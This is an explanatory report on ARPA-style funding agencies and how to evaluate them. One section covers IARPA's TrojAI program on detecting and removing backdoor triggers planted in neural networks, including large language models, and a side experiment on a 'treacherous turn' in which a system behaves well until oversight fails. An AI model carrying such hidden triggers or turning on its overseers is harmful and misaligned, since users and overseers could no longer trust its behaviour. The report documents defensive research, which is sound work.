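# ARPA-style research agencies beyond DARPA and their use for AI safety research

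## The program-manager model and how to tell whether it has been copied

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. The Eisenhower administration founded it as ARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. It has no laboratories of its own. Roughly a hundred program managers fund work at universities, companies and outside laboratories, and historians partly credit this funding for the Internet, the personal computer and the laser. Other US departments have since founded similar agencies for fields including intelligence, energy and health, and Germany and Britain have founded their own. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used this model to fund research on proving that AI systems are safe.

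These governments set out to copy a way of deciding who gets research money. Under the ARPA model, a program manager on a short contract sets a technical goal, designs a program to reach it, chooses the teams and can redirect or stop them. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) divides the model into four elements: an organization flexible enough to hire and sign contracts quickly, programs that managers design from the bottom up, managers' discretion over which projects to fund, and active management of those projects afterwards. Its description draws on DARPA and on ARPA-E, the energy agency. All four authors knew ARPA-E firsthand from working on the US National Academies' review of it, two of them as committee members.

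### One program, from hiring to closure

Suppose a materials scientist at a university thinks cement plants could operate without kilns. Under ordinary peer review, she writes a proposal for her own laboratory. A panel of experts scores it, and the funder pays for the proposals with the highest average scores. If hers is among them, she has a few years to pursue the idea more or less as she likes.

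An ARPA-style agency hires her instead. She takes leave from her post for three to five years and does no research of her own in that time. The agency can recruit her outside the normal civil-service rules, so it can make an offer faster and pay her more. Both sides know that she will go back to a laboratory or a company when her term ends.

Her first job is to turn a hunch into a program. At ARPA-E this can take up to 18 months of a 36-month contract, so most managers there create only one. She visits laboratories and cement firms, holds workshops, and looks for "white space", the agencies' term for a gap that nobody else is filling. She also sets a numerical target, such as cement at today's price with a tenth of the emissions. ARPA-E set such a target in 2010 for a program on storing electricity for the grid. Applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the storage industry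 has since adopted the figure as its own benchmark. In a conventional grant scheme the applicants propose the goals, so the funder's staff don't need their own view of what the research should achieve.

Then she has to persuade her superiors to back the program. At DARPA that means two people, her office director and the agency director, as Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the four authors above, notes in her 2009 essay *Cloning DARPA Successfully* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

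Say they agree, and she has $30 million to fund ten teams at $3 million each, the figures Azoulay and colleagues use to illustrate an ARPA-E program. She writes a call for proposals, and teams apply. A peer-review panel would average its members' scores, which tends to favor proposals that nobody strongly objects to, and research on such panels has found a bias against novelty. She can ignore such a panel's ranking. DARPA's managers don't have to consult outside reviewers. ARPA-E is under closer political scrutiny and does collect reviews, but its managers treat them as advice. In one program, more than half of the 22 winning proposals had scores too low to win under a strict ranking. Because she is choosing a set of projects, she can also deliberately fund two rival approaches to the same goal.

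A program manager can even assemble the teams herself. Robert Taylor, an ARPA program manager in the 1960s, awarded the contract for ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, to a group that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He chose the group over the large contractor Raytheon because he thought it was a better "cultural fit", a reason that a review panel would be unlikely to put in writing.

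A conventional funder mostly steps back after awarding the money, but an ARPA-style program manager stays involved. The funded teams, called performers, report to her every quarter against milestones. She can rewrite a milestone, move money from a stuck team to one that is ahead, extend a project or end it. At ARPA-E, managers lengthened projects and raised budgets more often than they cut them, but teams that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose their funding altogether.

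All this takes freedom away from researchers, and there is evidence that freedom helps them do influential work. An earlier study by Azoulay and two co-authors compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they please, with similarly qualified scientists whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants had fixed aims. The Hughes group published more high-impact papers. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in the ARPA model the manager does the exploring instead, by choosing an unproven goal, funding proposals that divide the reviewers and dropping projects that fail.

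The more discretion an agency gives a program manager, the more its results depend on hiring the right person. Her short contract also makes it harder to hold her accountable for those results. If she launches a program in month 18 of a three-year term, she will be gone before a three-year project finishes. Azoulay and colleagues concede that a program's failure need not affect its manager's next job. The remaining check is her reputation among the researchers she will soon work with again.

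They also suspect that the four elements work only in combination. For example, a program manager who can pick unusual projects but can't stop them has to keep funding risky work even when it is failing. They didn't test this idea and leave it to future research. If they are right, an agency could adopt the job title and the short contracts, keep its old selection panels, and gain very little.

### The manager as a connector

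The four elements describe what a manager is allowed to do. The best source on how managers spend their days is Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, first published in 2010. It draws mainly on about fifty interviews with managers, academics and people in industry, all of whom had worked on a handful of semiconductor technologies that one DARPA office supported between 1992 and 2008.

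One manager told her how he came to fund silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A startup founder had shown him that it could work. Then Jason Woo, of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought him a plot, with two data points, of how the material's electrical properties vary with its germanium content. "Two dots don't make a program", the manager replied, and asked for a third. Woo faxed a new chart the next day and got a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson, an IBM scientist, who said that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million.

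None of this was the manager's own idea, but he may well have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing, since leading scientists tend to guard early results. DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops, so the startup's founder and Meyerson, who never published or patented together, had to listen to each other's presentations. Fuchs calls the manager "the central node to which ideas flow" in *ARPA*, a set of slides from 2019.

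Her interviewees described two further services. Others took DARPA's funding as a sign that a direction was worth backing. A manager said that it gave IBM the validation to spend its own funds, and a professor said that grants from the National Science Foundation usually arrive "in a second wave". The managers of the 1990s also took some pride in not funding a technology for long, and expected a company to carry it on.

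The later part of the study covers the years after 2001, when a new director, Tony Tether, made major changes. The share of DARPA's money that went to universities fell by nearly half. Teams faced a go/no-go review, typically every six to nine months, and in many programs a university or startup could take part only under an established company. Computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs found that the managers were still sounding out researchers, funding common themes and making rivals present to each other, but with different people. Tight milestones were not new either. George Heilmeier had insisted on them as director in the 1970s, while the DARPA of the 1960s and 1990s preferred to fund good people and give them more freedom. So a copy can closely resemble the DARPA of one decade but not that of another.

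Her evidence is good on how managers work but much weaker on whether they made the difference, because it comes from one office and from people who took part, and two of the four technologies in the study had already reached production. By the manager's own account, IBM was already pursuing silicon-germanium before he called. He may have sped up the work by years or only by months, and interviews can't establish which.

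The study is slightly discouraging for anyone who wants to copy DARPA. A law can grant the power to hire and sign contracts, but it cannot supply someone whom a field's leading researchers will talk to and who knows which of them to call.

### Where the model ought to work

Azoulay and colleagues do not recommend the model for everything. They call a problem "ARPA-ble" if it meets three conditions.

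The program-manager model requires a mission with measurable goals. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, a large NIH effort to understand the human brain, would qualify, since nobody can say how much of the brain is already understood. Without a way to measure progress, a manager can't set milestones or justify stopping anyone's work.

The technology also has to be young. The authors describe progress as an S-curve, in which a given amount of effort improves a new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. The model suits technologies near the bottom of the curve, which already exist but have had few people working on them and still have a lot of room to improve. Making small improvements to a mature product is a job for industry. Research with no intended use also falls outside the model, though an ARPA project may have to do some basic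 science along the way.

The last condition is that something makes it hard to bring technology from the laboratory to market. In energy, new firms need a great deal of capital and compete with incumbents from the start. In defense, secrecy can stop a company from selling its product elsewhere. Their counterexample is drug development, where large companies routinely buy startups once a drug has come through early trials. Writers about DARPA disagree on whether the model also needs an in-house buyer, as DARPA has in the armed services.

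Kilnless cement would meet all three conditions. But the conditions come from reasoning about two agencies, and nobody has compared ARPA-style programs that meet them with programs that don't. So they are best read as a list of points where a copy is likely to have trouble.

### The copies, and what to ask of them

Researchers have disagreed about the copies. In 2009, when ARPA-E had one program manager and no director, Fuchs doubted in *Issues in Science and Technology* that they had adopted much more than DARPA's initials. In 2018, Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* treated DARPA, ARPA-E and the intelligence agency IARPA as a single model and called it proven. The same year, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that empirical evaluation of the model "remains elusive", partly because nobody can count one-in-a-thousand successes within a political timetable. Bonvillian's case rests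 largely on how the agencies are organized and on early results that looked promising, which is a lower standard of evidence than Azoulay and colleagues have in mind.

The table lists DARPA and the five other agencies whose records are relevant. Most founding dates, and the fiscal 2023 budgets of ARPA-E and ARPA-H, come from a guide by IFP, a Washington think tank. The guide has no budget figure for IARPA or the German agency SPRIND. DARPA's budget comes from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The DARPA figure combines $4.32 billion in regular funds with $467 million from a separate law, and the department has asked for $5.04 billion for fiscal 2027. ARIA's budget is the allocation that DSIT, the British science ministry, announced for 2025/26.

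| Agency | Founded | Sponsor | Budget | Title of the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (US, defense) | 1958 | Department of Defense (now Department of War) | $4.79bn (fiscal 2026) | Program manager |
| IARPA (US, intelligence) | 2006; operating from 2007 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | – | Program manager |
| ARPA-E (US, energy) | 2007; first funds in 2009 | Department of Energy | $470m (fiscal 2023) | Program director |
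| SPRIND (Germany) | 2019 | Federal government | – | Innovation manager |
| ARPA-H (US, health) | 2022 | Department of Health and Human Services | $1.5bn (fiscal 2023) | Program manager |
| ARIA (UK) | 2023 | DSIT | £184m (2025/26) | Programme Director |

The European Innovation Council and Japan have no row because they placed program managers inside existing funders.

"Did they copy DARPA?" is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

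Whether an agency received the model's powers can mostly be checked in its statutes, budget rules and contracts. The powers to look for are hiring outside the civil-service rules, overruling reviewers, shifting money between teams and ending projects early. Statements of intent are weaker evidence. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026), the chair writes that Programme Directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect funding, but a reader would still need to see which rules give them that freedom.

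**Did its managers use those powers to act differently from an ordinary funder?** An agency's managers may have these powers on paper and still fund whatever reviewers ranked highest, then let each project run its full length. The useful evidence is a comparison of review scores with funding decisions, and lists of the projects that managers cut short, enlarged or rewrote.

**Were the results better than the money would otherwise have produced?** Counting patents, papers and startups doesn't answer this, because strong teams would have produced some of them with another funder's money. One alternative is a near-miss comparison between the applicants an agency funded and those it narrowly rejected, but this requires records that agencies seldom release. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative analysis that used an ARPA agency's internal program data, and it covered ARPA-E.

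## IARPA: scored tournaments, independent testing and research on AI vulnerabilities

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Like DARPA, it has no laboratories of its own, and its program managers do much the same job as DARPA's, also for limited terms. A typical program lasts only three to five years, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*, so a manager who starts one soon after arriving can hope to see it finish. According to a 2013 version of IARPA's *Organization*, the agency's rule was to start nothing without both a good idea and "an exceptional program manager".

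IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the questions that George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, expected every proposal to answer. The last one is "What are your mid-term and final exams?"

IARPA usually pays several teams to work on the same problem and a separate organization, often a government laboratory, to test them. The testers hold data that the teams never see, and they score every team in the same way. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that the agency spent more time on independent evaluation than on anything else. The agency had just hired a chief of testing.

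Independent testing addresses a weakness in the ARPA model. A program manager who chose the goal and the teams has a strong incentive to see progress, and so do the teams. With an outside tester, she still decides which teams to fund and which to drop, but she has a score that neither she nor the teams produced.

The intelligence agencies are IARPA's in-house customers. An agency that wants a program advises on it beforehand, sends people to follow it and plans how to use the results, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*.

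### ACE: scoring forecasts of world events

IARPA's best-known program is probably Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA wanted to find the best ways to get probabilities from a large group of people and combine them into one forecast. Five teams competed, two led by universities and three by outside research and engineering contractors.

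ACE asked questions with a definite answer and a deadline, because a vague forecast, such as that a war is "quite possible", can't be scored. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away. The organizers also picked questions for which a reasonable probability estimate was between 10 and 90 percent, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains. Without that rule, a team could have scored well by predicting events that were almost certain to happen.

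The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For each possible answer, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then add up the squares. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 75 percent to "yes" and 25 percent to "no":

- If the answer is yes, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.
- If the answer is no, it is (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125.

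Someone who says 50-50 always scores 0.5, and someone who is certain scores 0 or 2.

Forecasters get the best average score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of "yes" is 75 percent, a forecaster who says so will average 0.375 over many such questions. If she says 100 percent, she will be right three times in four and average 0.5, the same as if she had said 50 percent every time.

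IARPA also ran a control group, which answered the same questions and represented the state of the art. The objective was to beat its forecasts by more than 50 percent. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project won, and by the end it was beating the control group by more than 70 percent. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the team, reports that the project recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts. When IARPA (2017) released the data, it highlighted the finding that the average forecast of the people with the best records was more accurate than individual forecasts.

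Public accounts are vague about what "70 percent better" means. If it means a Brier score 70 percent lower, an illustrative control-group average of 0.40 would correspond to a winning score of 0.12, about what a forecaster would get by saying 75 percent every time and always being right. A 2016 forum post, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, asks who was in the control group and whether "10% better" meant a score 10 percent lower, and calls the details "oddly elusive". The margin was large on any reading, but its exact size is hard to interpret without the control group's scores.

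ACE is still unusually good evidence by the standards of research funding. Rival methods were tested on the same questions at the same time, and their forecasts were scored against what happened. Comparison with the control group shows that the Good Judgment Project's methods worked better than a simpler way of collecting forecasts. It can't show that IARPA was necessary, since Tetlock had already studied expert forecasts for years. However, an ordinary grant scheme seems unlikely to pay five teams to answer the same questions.

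It is harder to establish whether the intelligence agencies then used the methods. The press coverage that IARPA collected on its ACE page includes articles about the NBA finals, farming and business, so the methods attracted outside interest. But neither this coverage nor the accuracy figures are evidence that analysts at any agency changed how they forecast.

### TrojAI: finding hidden triggers in neural networks

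In ACE, world events supplied the right answers. In TrojAI, a program on the security of AI models, the testers had to manufacture them.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior planted in a neural network, usually by tampering with its training data. The network works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a traffic sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small colored shape on them. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The program was designed for a situation in which an agency has obtained a finished model from an outside supplier, can't see the training data, and has to decide whether to trust the model.

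The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories also supplied evaluators. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that together they built 19,264 models, about half with trojans. They released the models in rounds, each covering one kind of task. A round usually had a public set for the teams to practice on, a hidden test set and a second hidden set in reserve.

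Four research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and return the probability that it contains a trojan. They sent their software to NIST, which ran it on a server with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours. NIST ran the tests itself because the aim was a tool that worked without human help, and researchers running the test on their own computers could have examined a puzzling model by hand. This arrangement required a lot of extra software engineering from the teams.

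With so many attempts, a team might have learned the hidden test by trial and error. NIST checked for this in an image round by also running the detectors on the reserve set. As expected, the detectors did better on the practice models than on hidden ones, but they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the reserve set. So they had overfitted to the practice models but not to the test set.

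The choice of score caused more trouble. NIST began with cross-entropy, which penalizes a wrong answer very heavily if the detector was confident. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.69, and teams had to get below 0.345 to beat an early round. They soon learned to make their most confident answers less extreme, and spent considerable time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. The program later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

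The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behavior. It takes far more computing but held up better as models grew. The table draws on Reese and colleagues' main results. The trigger-inversion column covers the best team in each round, and the weight-analysis column covers a single set of tools in rounds from late 2022 to early 2024.

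| Type of model | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | – | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents trained by reward) | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is the least well-supported number in the table. It comes from 12 test models whose triggers were fixed phrases that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators then ran the four detectors that had earned perfect scores on 12 other models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger, since a model with many users gives it many chances to work. In an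 earlier round on question answering, though, weaker triggers had barely hurt the detectors, with a median loss of less than 0.05.

A detector built for one image round also often did poorly on the models of another, although one team, which included Purdue University, improved at this with each round. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work. The teams also had to deal with false alarms, because clean models can acquire something like a trojan by accident. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut almost as if someone had planted it.

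From 2022 the program also covered repairing models that contained trojans. NIST's measure, fidelity, multiplies the share of the trojan's success that a repair removes by the share of the model's normal performance that remains. If a repair halves the trigger's success rate and reduces accuracy by a tenth, its fidelity is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9. For large language models, the best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from around the end of 2024 scored 0.52, while an entry with the same name as NIST's template code scored 0.45. The 0.52 overstates how well the entry removed trojans, because clean models count as fully repaired, so an entry that changed nothing would still get points for them.

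One side experiment tested for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", the worry in AI safety that a system might behave well only until its overseers can no longer stop it. The evaluators trained systems in simple simulated environments whose rewards favored such a turn. None emerged, though the evaluators could easily plant the behavior on purpose. The failure to produce it through training is weak evidence about larger systems, and Reese and colleagues list the question for future research.

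They conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but not eliminate it. Removing a trojan completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so they recommend several layers of defense, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use. They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". The perfect detection score offers limited reassurance because the language models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and newer attacks can use an abstract topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

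IARPA's program manager, the funded teams and the testers are among the authors, so they are describing their own program. The detection scores are more trustworthy than the general claims of impact because of how NIST produced them.

TrojAI is also decent evidence that an IARPA manager can change a program's direction. The program was originally meant to detect trojans, and its first rounds covered only image classifiers. After Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023, with weights that researchers could inspect, the program was able to add rounds on large language models, and it emphasized repair more in its final year. Working in rounds made these changes easier because each round could set a different problem.

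### BENGAL and the programs of 2026

IARPA's next program on weaknesses in AI, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), deals with large language models as tools for intelligence analysts. In its call for proposals, *BENGAL BAA* (2023), the agency asked for something like virus-scanning software for these models.

IARPA's *BENGAL* lists three topics for the program. The first is hallucination, where a model produces false or unsupported statements. The second is leakage, where a user may be able to combine harmless facts from a model into something secret. The teams will look for ways to spot such attempts and to make a model "unlearn" sensitive material. The third is how to get reliable answers when some of a model's sources are biased, incomplete or deliberately poisoned. In 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL BAA Technical Description Draft C* also asked for systems that avoid unwarranted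 bias and toxic output. The current description no longer mentions either, although the program's name still includes the word "bias".

Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California are doing the research. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the independent tester.

BENGAL's timetable is less impressive than its design. IARPA issued the call in November 2023 and closed it in February 2024, but the two-year effort didn't begin until 2026, and language models changed enormously in the meantime. Azoulay and colleagues identified speed in hiring and contracting as one of four elements of the ARPA model, and IARPA lacked it here, whatever the reason for the delay.

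*IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes five more AI programs that the agency announced in April 2026. They would use AI to help design circuits, answer questions from satellite data, decode slang, infer a video's filming location from its sound and images, and assess neurological conditions from video. None is about weaknesses in AI models, so none is a successor to TrojAI or BENGAL. The programs use a more flexible type of contract for prototypes, intended to speed up awards and attract commercial firms. IARPA links the change to the restructuring of its parent office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

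### What outsiders can check

No public study appears to measure what IARPA's programs achieved for the agencies they serve. Outsiders can reanalyze the Good Judgment Project's forecasts and test their own detectors on the TrojAI models, which is more than most funders offer. But this only helps show whether a technology worked.

Secrecy makes the rest hard to evaluate. An intelligence agency has good reasons not to disclose which tools its analysts use, how often those tools fail or what they replaced. Outsiders also lack the records of rejected proposals needed to compare funded projects with those that narrowly missed funding.

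Test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness. Rob Rahmer, who has been an IARPA program manager, says in the podcast episode IARPA's *Disbelief to Doubt* that agencies adopt many technologies that miss their final targets, because they are still better than what the agencies had before. If he is right, a program can miss its targets and still be worth the money. But a funder has reason to want this to be true, and nobody without a security clearance can check it.

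An internal evaluator with a security clearance could probably assess IARPA's results. The agency should have scores for every team in its tournaments, including the losers, and its customers are other parts of the same government. The evaluator could ask those customers which tools they adopted and still use, then publish the totals without naming any tool.

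## ARPA-E: the copy with the most evaluation evidence

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds early-stage energy technology for the US Department of Energy. Congress created it in 2007 on the recommendation of the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science. Its original goals were to develop technology that would reduce energy imports, cut greenhouse gas emissions and improve energy efficiency. In 2020 Congress added the goals of handling nuclear waste better and making the energy system more resilient.

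Researchers know more about ARPA-E than about the other copies of DARPA, partly because of how it chooses projects. ARPA-E's managers collect reviewers' scores for full proposals but may ignore them, so researchers can compare the managers' choices with what the reviewers would have funded. Nobody can make that comparison at DARPA, where managers don't have to collect outside reviews. ARPA-E has also given researchers access to its files. Only two academics had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives, as far as Azoulay and colleagues knew in 2018.

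### From concept paper to contract

Most ARPA-E programs are "focused", meaning that one program manager asks for ways to reach a particular technical target. One example is BEEST, a 2010 program on batteries for electric cars. A lithium-ion battery system then cost about $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, and ARPA-E wanted designs that could cost $250 or less. Roughly every three years, ARPA-E also runs an OPEN program, in which applicants can propose anything that fits the agency's mission and several managers share the decisions.

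*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how ARPA-E selects projects. An applicant first sends a concept paper, a brief summary of the idea. Outside experts review it, and ARPA-E encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. A second set of reviewers scores the proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants may reply to the reviews, so the manager can see whether they can answer objections. The manager then sends recommendations to the agency's director, who makes the formal decision and nearly always follows them.

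ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers by the end of 2015 and chosen about 5 percent of them, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The selection rate averaged about 11 percent in focused programs and 2 percent in OPEN programs.

ARPA-E then negotiates a budget and milestones with each winner. The average award was $2.3 million. Most agreements require teams to pay a minimum share of the cost, set between 5 and 20 percent. The rule is meant to make companies take the project seriously by putting their own money at stake, but one former manager told the Academies' committee that it brings few benefits and may discourage companies from applying.

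### Traffic lights, extensions and early endings

Every quarter the manager meets each team and rates its project green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. Over ARPA-E's first six years, 55 percent of ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red.

A red rating was often temporary. About a third of red projects had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters and ran to the end. A rule that closed every project after two red quarters would have ended those projects too.

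Managers also change milestones. If a team misses one, the manager tries to find out what the team has learned, and may then lower the target, postpone the milestone or drop it. If the team meets one easily, the manager may make the next one harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change is probably higher, because ARPA-E's database had no separate record of changes to a milestone's target or date.

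This flexibility makes the ratings harder to interpret. A manager can turn a yellow project green by making its milestones easier, and an outsider who sees only the colors can't tell this from real progress.

Few projects ended early. The committee counted 25 among 440 completed projects, or about 6 percent, but elsewhere in the same chapter it counts only 234 completed projects, which would put the share nearer 11 percent. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their last quarter. The average project received an extra $200,000 and another half a year.

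In ARPA-E's early years, managers seldom ended a project that wasn't already in serious trouble. They seem to have been less selective than the Department of Energy (2025) suggested in its fiscal 2026 budget request, when it wrote that ARPA-E's strict milestones allow it to move funds quickly "towards only the most promising technologies".

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, treat these powers as "real options", a term from finance for the right to abandon, shrink or expand an investment after learning more about it. This right makes risky projects cheaper to try, because the funder can stop paying if the results are poor. But their study is descriptive, so it can't show whether ARPA-E's interventions produced better technology than leaving the teams alone would have. Testing that would require a control group of similar teams in whose projects ARPA-E didn't intervene.

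Each project also has a technology-to-market adviser, who helps the team plan how to sell or license what it develops and negotiates commercial milestones alongside the technical ones. ARPA-E introduced these advisers around 2011 because it has no in-house buyer, as DARPA has in the armed services. By 2017 it had 13 of them. Young companies, especially those that had grown out of university research, told the committee that the help worked well. Companies that already knew how to market a product said that it added little.

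The committee worried that the advisers might make some teams look for investors before anyone knew whether the technology worked. It also thought it unreasonable to expect an energy technology to go from concept to market within a three-year project. It recommended that ARPA-E make full commercial plans optional and encourage them mainly for teams likely to benefit, such as academics. Its evidence came from interviews and case studies, so the advisers' effect on sales or investment remained unknown.

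### What the National Academies found in 2017

Congress had ordered a review of ARPA-E after its first six years. The review committee consulted the founding director and current and former managers, attended workshops and kickoff meetings, and wrote case studies. It also hired Goldstein and Kearney as consultants to analyze anonymized records of applications, review scores, quarterly reports and results.

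Its clearest finding was that the managers have real autonomy. If ARPA-E had selected projects strictly by reviewers' scores, it would have rejected 49 percent of the ones it chose. This share ranged from about 30 percent in one focused program to 91 percent in another, so some managers followed the reviewers much more closely than others.

The committee also checked whether managers' short contracts hurt projects. About 70 percent of projects changed managers at least once, but these were no more likely than the others to end early or to finish on red. They were more likely to produce a patent application, though probably not because changing managers helped. The analysis controlled for a project's planned length but not for later extensions, and a project that runs longer has more time both to change managers and to file for a patent.

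The committee's comparison with DARPA, as both agencies were in 2017, includes these differences:

| | DARPA | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $3bn | About $280m |
| Program managers | Nearly 100 | About 15 |
| Outside peer review | No | Yes, as advice |
| Call for any idea within the mission | Always open | About every three years |
| Money for a multiyear project | Set aside year by year | Set aside in full in the first year |
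| Support for all the technologies a goal requires | Yes | No |

Most of the differences come from funding. ARPA-E sets aside a project's full cost at the start in case Congress gives the agency nothing the next year. DARPA can expect to be funded next year, so its offices can work on a field for decades and pay for every technology that a new capability requires. ARPA-E copied the manager's powers fairly closely, but it is too small to copy this long-term, broad support for a field.

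Some other offices in the Energy Department have copied ARPA-E. The office for energy efficiency and renewables adopted concept papers, gave its managers more say over awards and began using agreements it could end early. ARPA-E's first program manager, David Danielson, had gone on to run that office. The office for electricity was also interested, but one of its officials said its managers stay so long that they acquire constituencies, which makes frank debate harder. The fossil fuel office's representative answered "no" when the committee asked whether any of ARPA-E's methods were worth transferring, although the office had picked up 3 of the 15 projects in an ARPA-E program on carbon capture.

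The committee could not yet judge whether ARPA-E had changed how the country produces or uses energy. Marrison's *ARPA-E successful in short term, needs longer life* quotes the committee's conclusion that the agency "cannot reasonably be expected to have completely fulfilled those goals". Physics Today reported at the time that a quarter of projects had attracted further funding, half had led to peer-reviewed papers and 13 percent had produced patents. The committee was frustrated at having to assess the agency so early, and warned that pressure for quick successes could do harm. It suggested that later reviewers check whether the low-scoring projects eventually produce both more big successes and more complete failures.

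At one point the committee claimed more than its evidence supported. It wrote of "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices could do at least as well as choices made with less discretion. But it had no results for the proposals that reviewers liked and ARPA-E turned down.

### Choosing against the reviewers' scores

A manager can have good reasons to pass over the proposal with the higher average. Suppose the materials scientist running the kilnless cement program has to choose between two proposals, each costing $3 million. Three reviewers have scored them out of 5:

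- Proposal A, a cleaner way to heat the raw materials, gets 4, 4 and 4, an average of 4.0.
- Proposal B, which makes cement with electricity at room temperature, gets 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7.

If she followed the ranking strictly, she would fund A. However, the reviewers agree that A would cut emissions by about a third, so even if it succeeded completely, it would miss her target of nine-tenths. B could reach the target, but the third reviewer thinks its electrodes will corrode within days.

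Suppose she gives B a one-in-five chance of working. If she funded ten projects like B with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Ten projects like A would all produce working technologies, but none could reach the target.

She can also stop B early. If a $500,000 test can settle the corrosion question, testing ten such projects costs $5 million. On average two pass, and finishing those costs another $5 million. She would expect to spend about $10 million in total, rather than $30 million to run all ten to the end.

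Divided scores alone are not a reason to fund a proposal, because the third reviewer may have noticed a fatal flaw that the other two missed. The program director can't tell this from the scores. She has to read the comments and the applicants' reply, which is why so much depends on her expertise.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined whether ARPA-E's managers choose this way. They studied 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 focused programs between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E chose 31 percent. They left out the OPEN programs because no single manager made those decisions. For each program, they worked out which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had chosen the same number strictly by average score.

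Goldstein and Kearney then looked at 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total. Under a strict ranking by average score, 55 percent of them would not have been funded. The share was still about half when proposals were ranked by their lowest or highest score. If managers had ignored the scores, it would have been closer to 69 percent, so managers gave the reviewers some weight, but much less than a panel would. An extra point on the average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of funding, compared with about 47 percentage points under a strict ranking.

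Among proposals with the same average score, managers were more likely to pick those with more divided scores. This finding is somewhat fragile, because it lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The same change strengthened a related finding, that a high top score helped a proposal even after accounting for its middle score, while a low bottom score didn't seem to hurt it.

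Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than their scores would predict. But the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews and was one of fifteen that Goldstein and Kearney tested, so this result may be due to chance.

In the interviews, managers gave other reasons for departing from the scores. They wanted several different approaches in each program, and an outside reviewer who has read only a few of the proposals can't judge that balance. Some managers mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout. Managers also knew some of the reviewers, and might discount a score from someone working outside their field.

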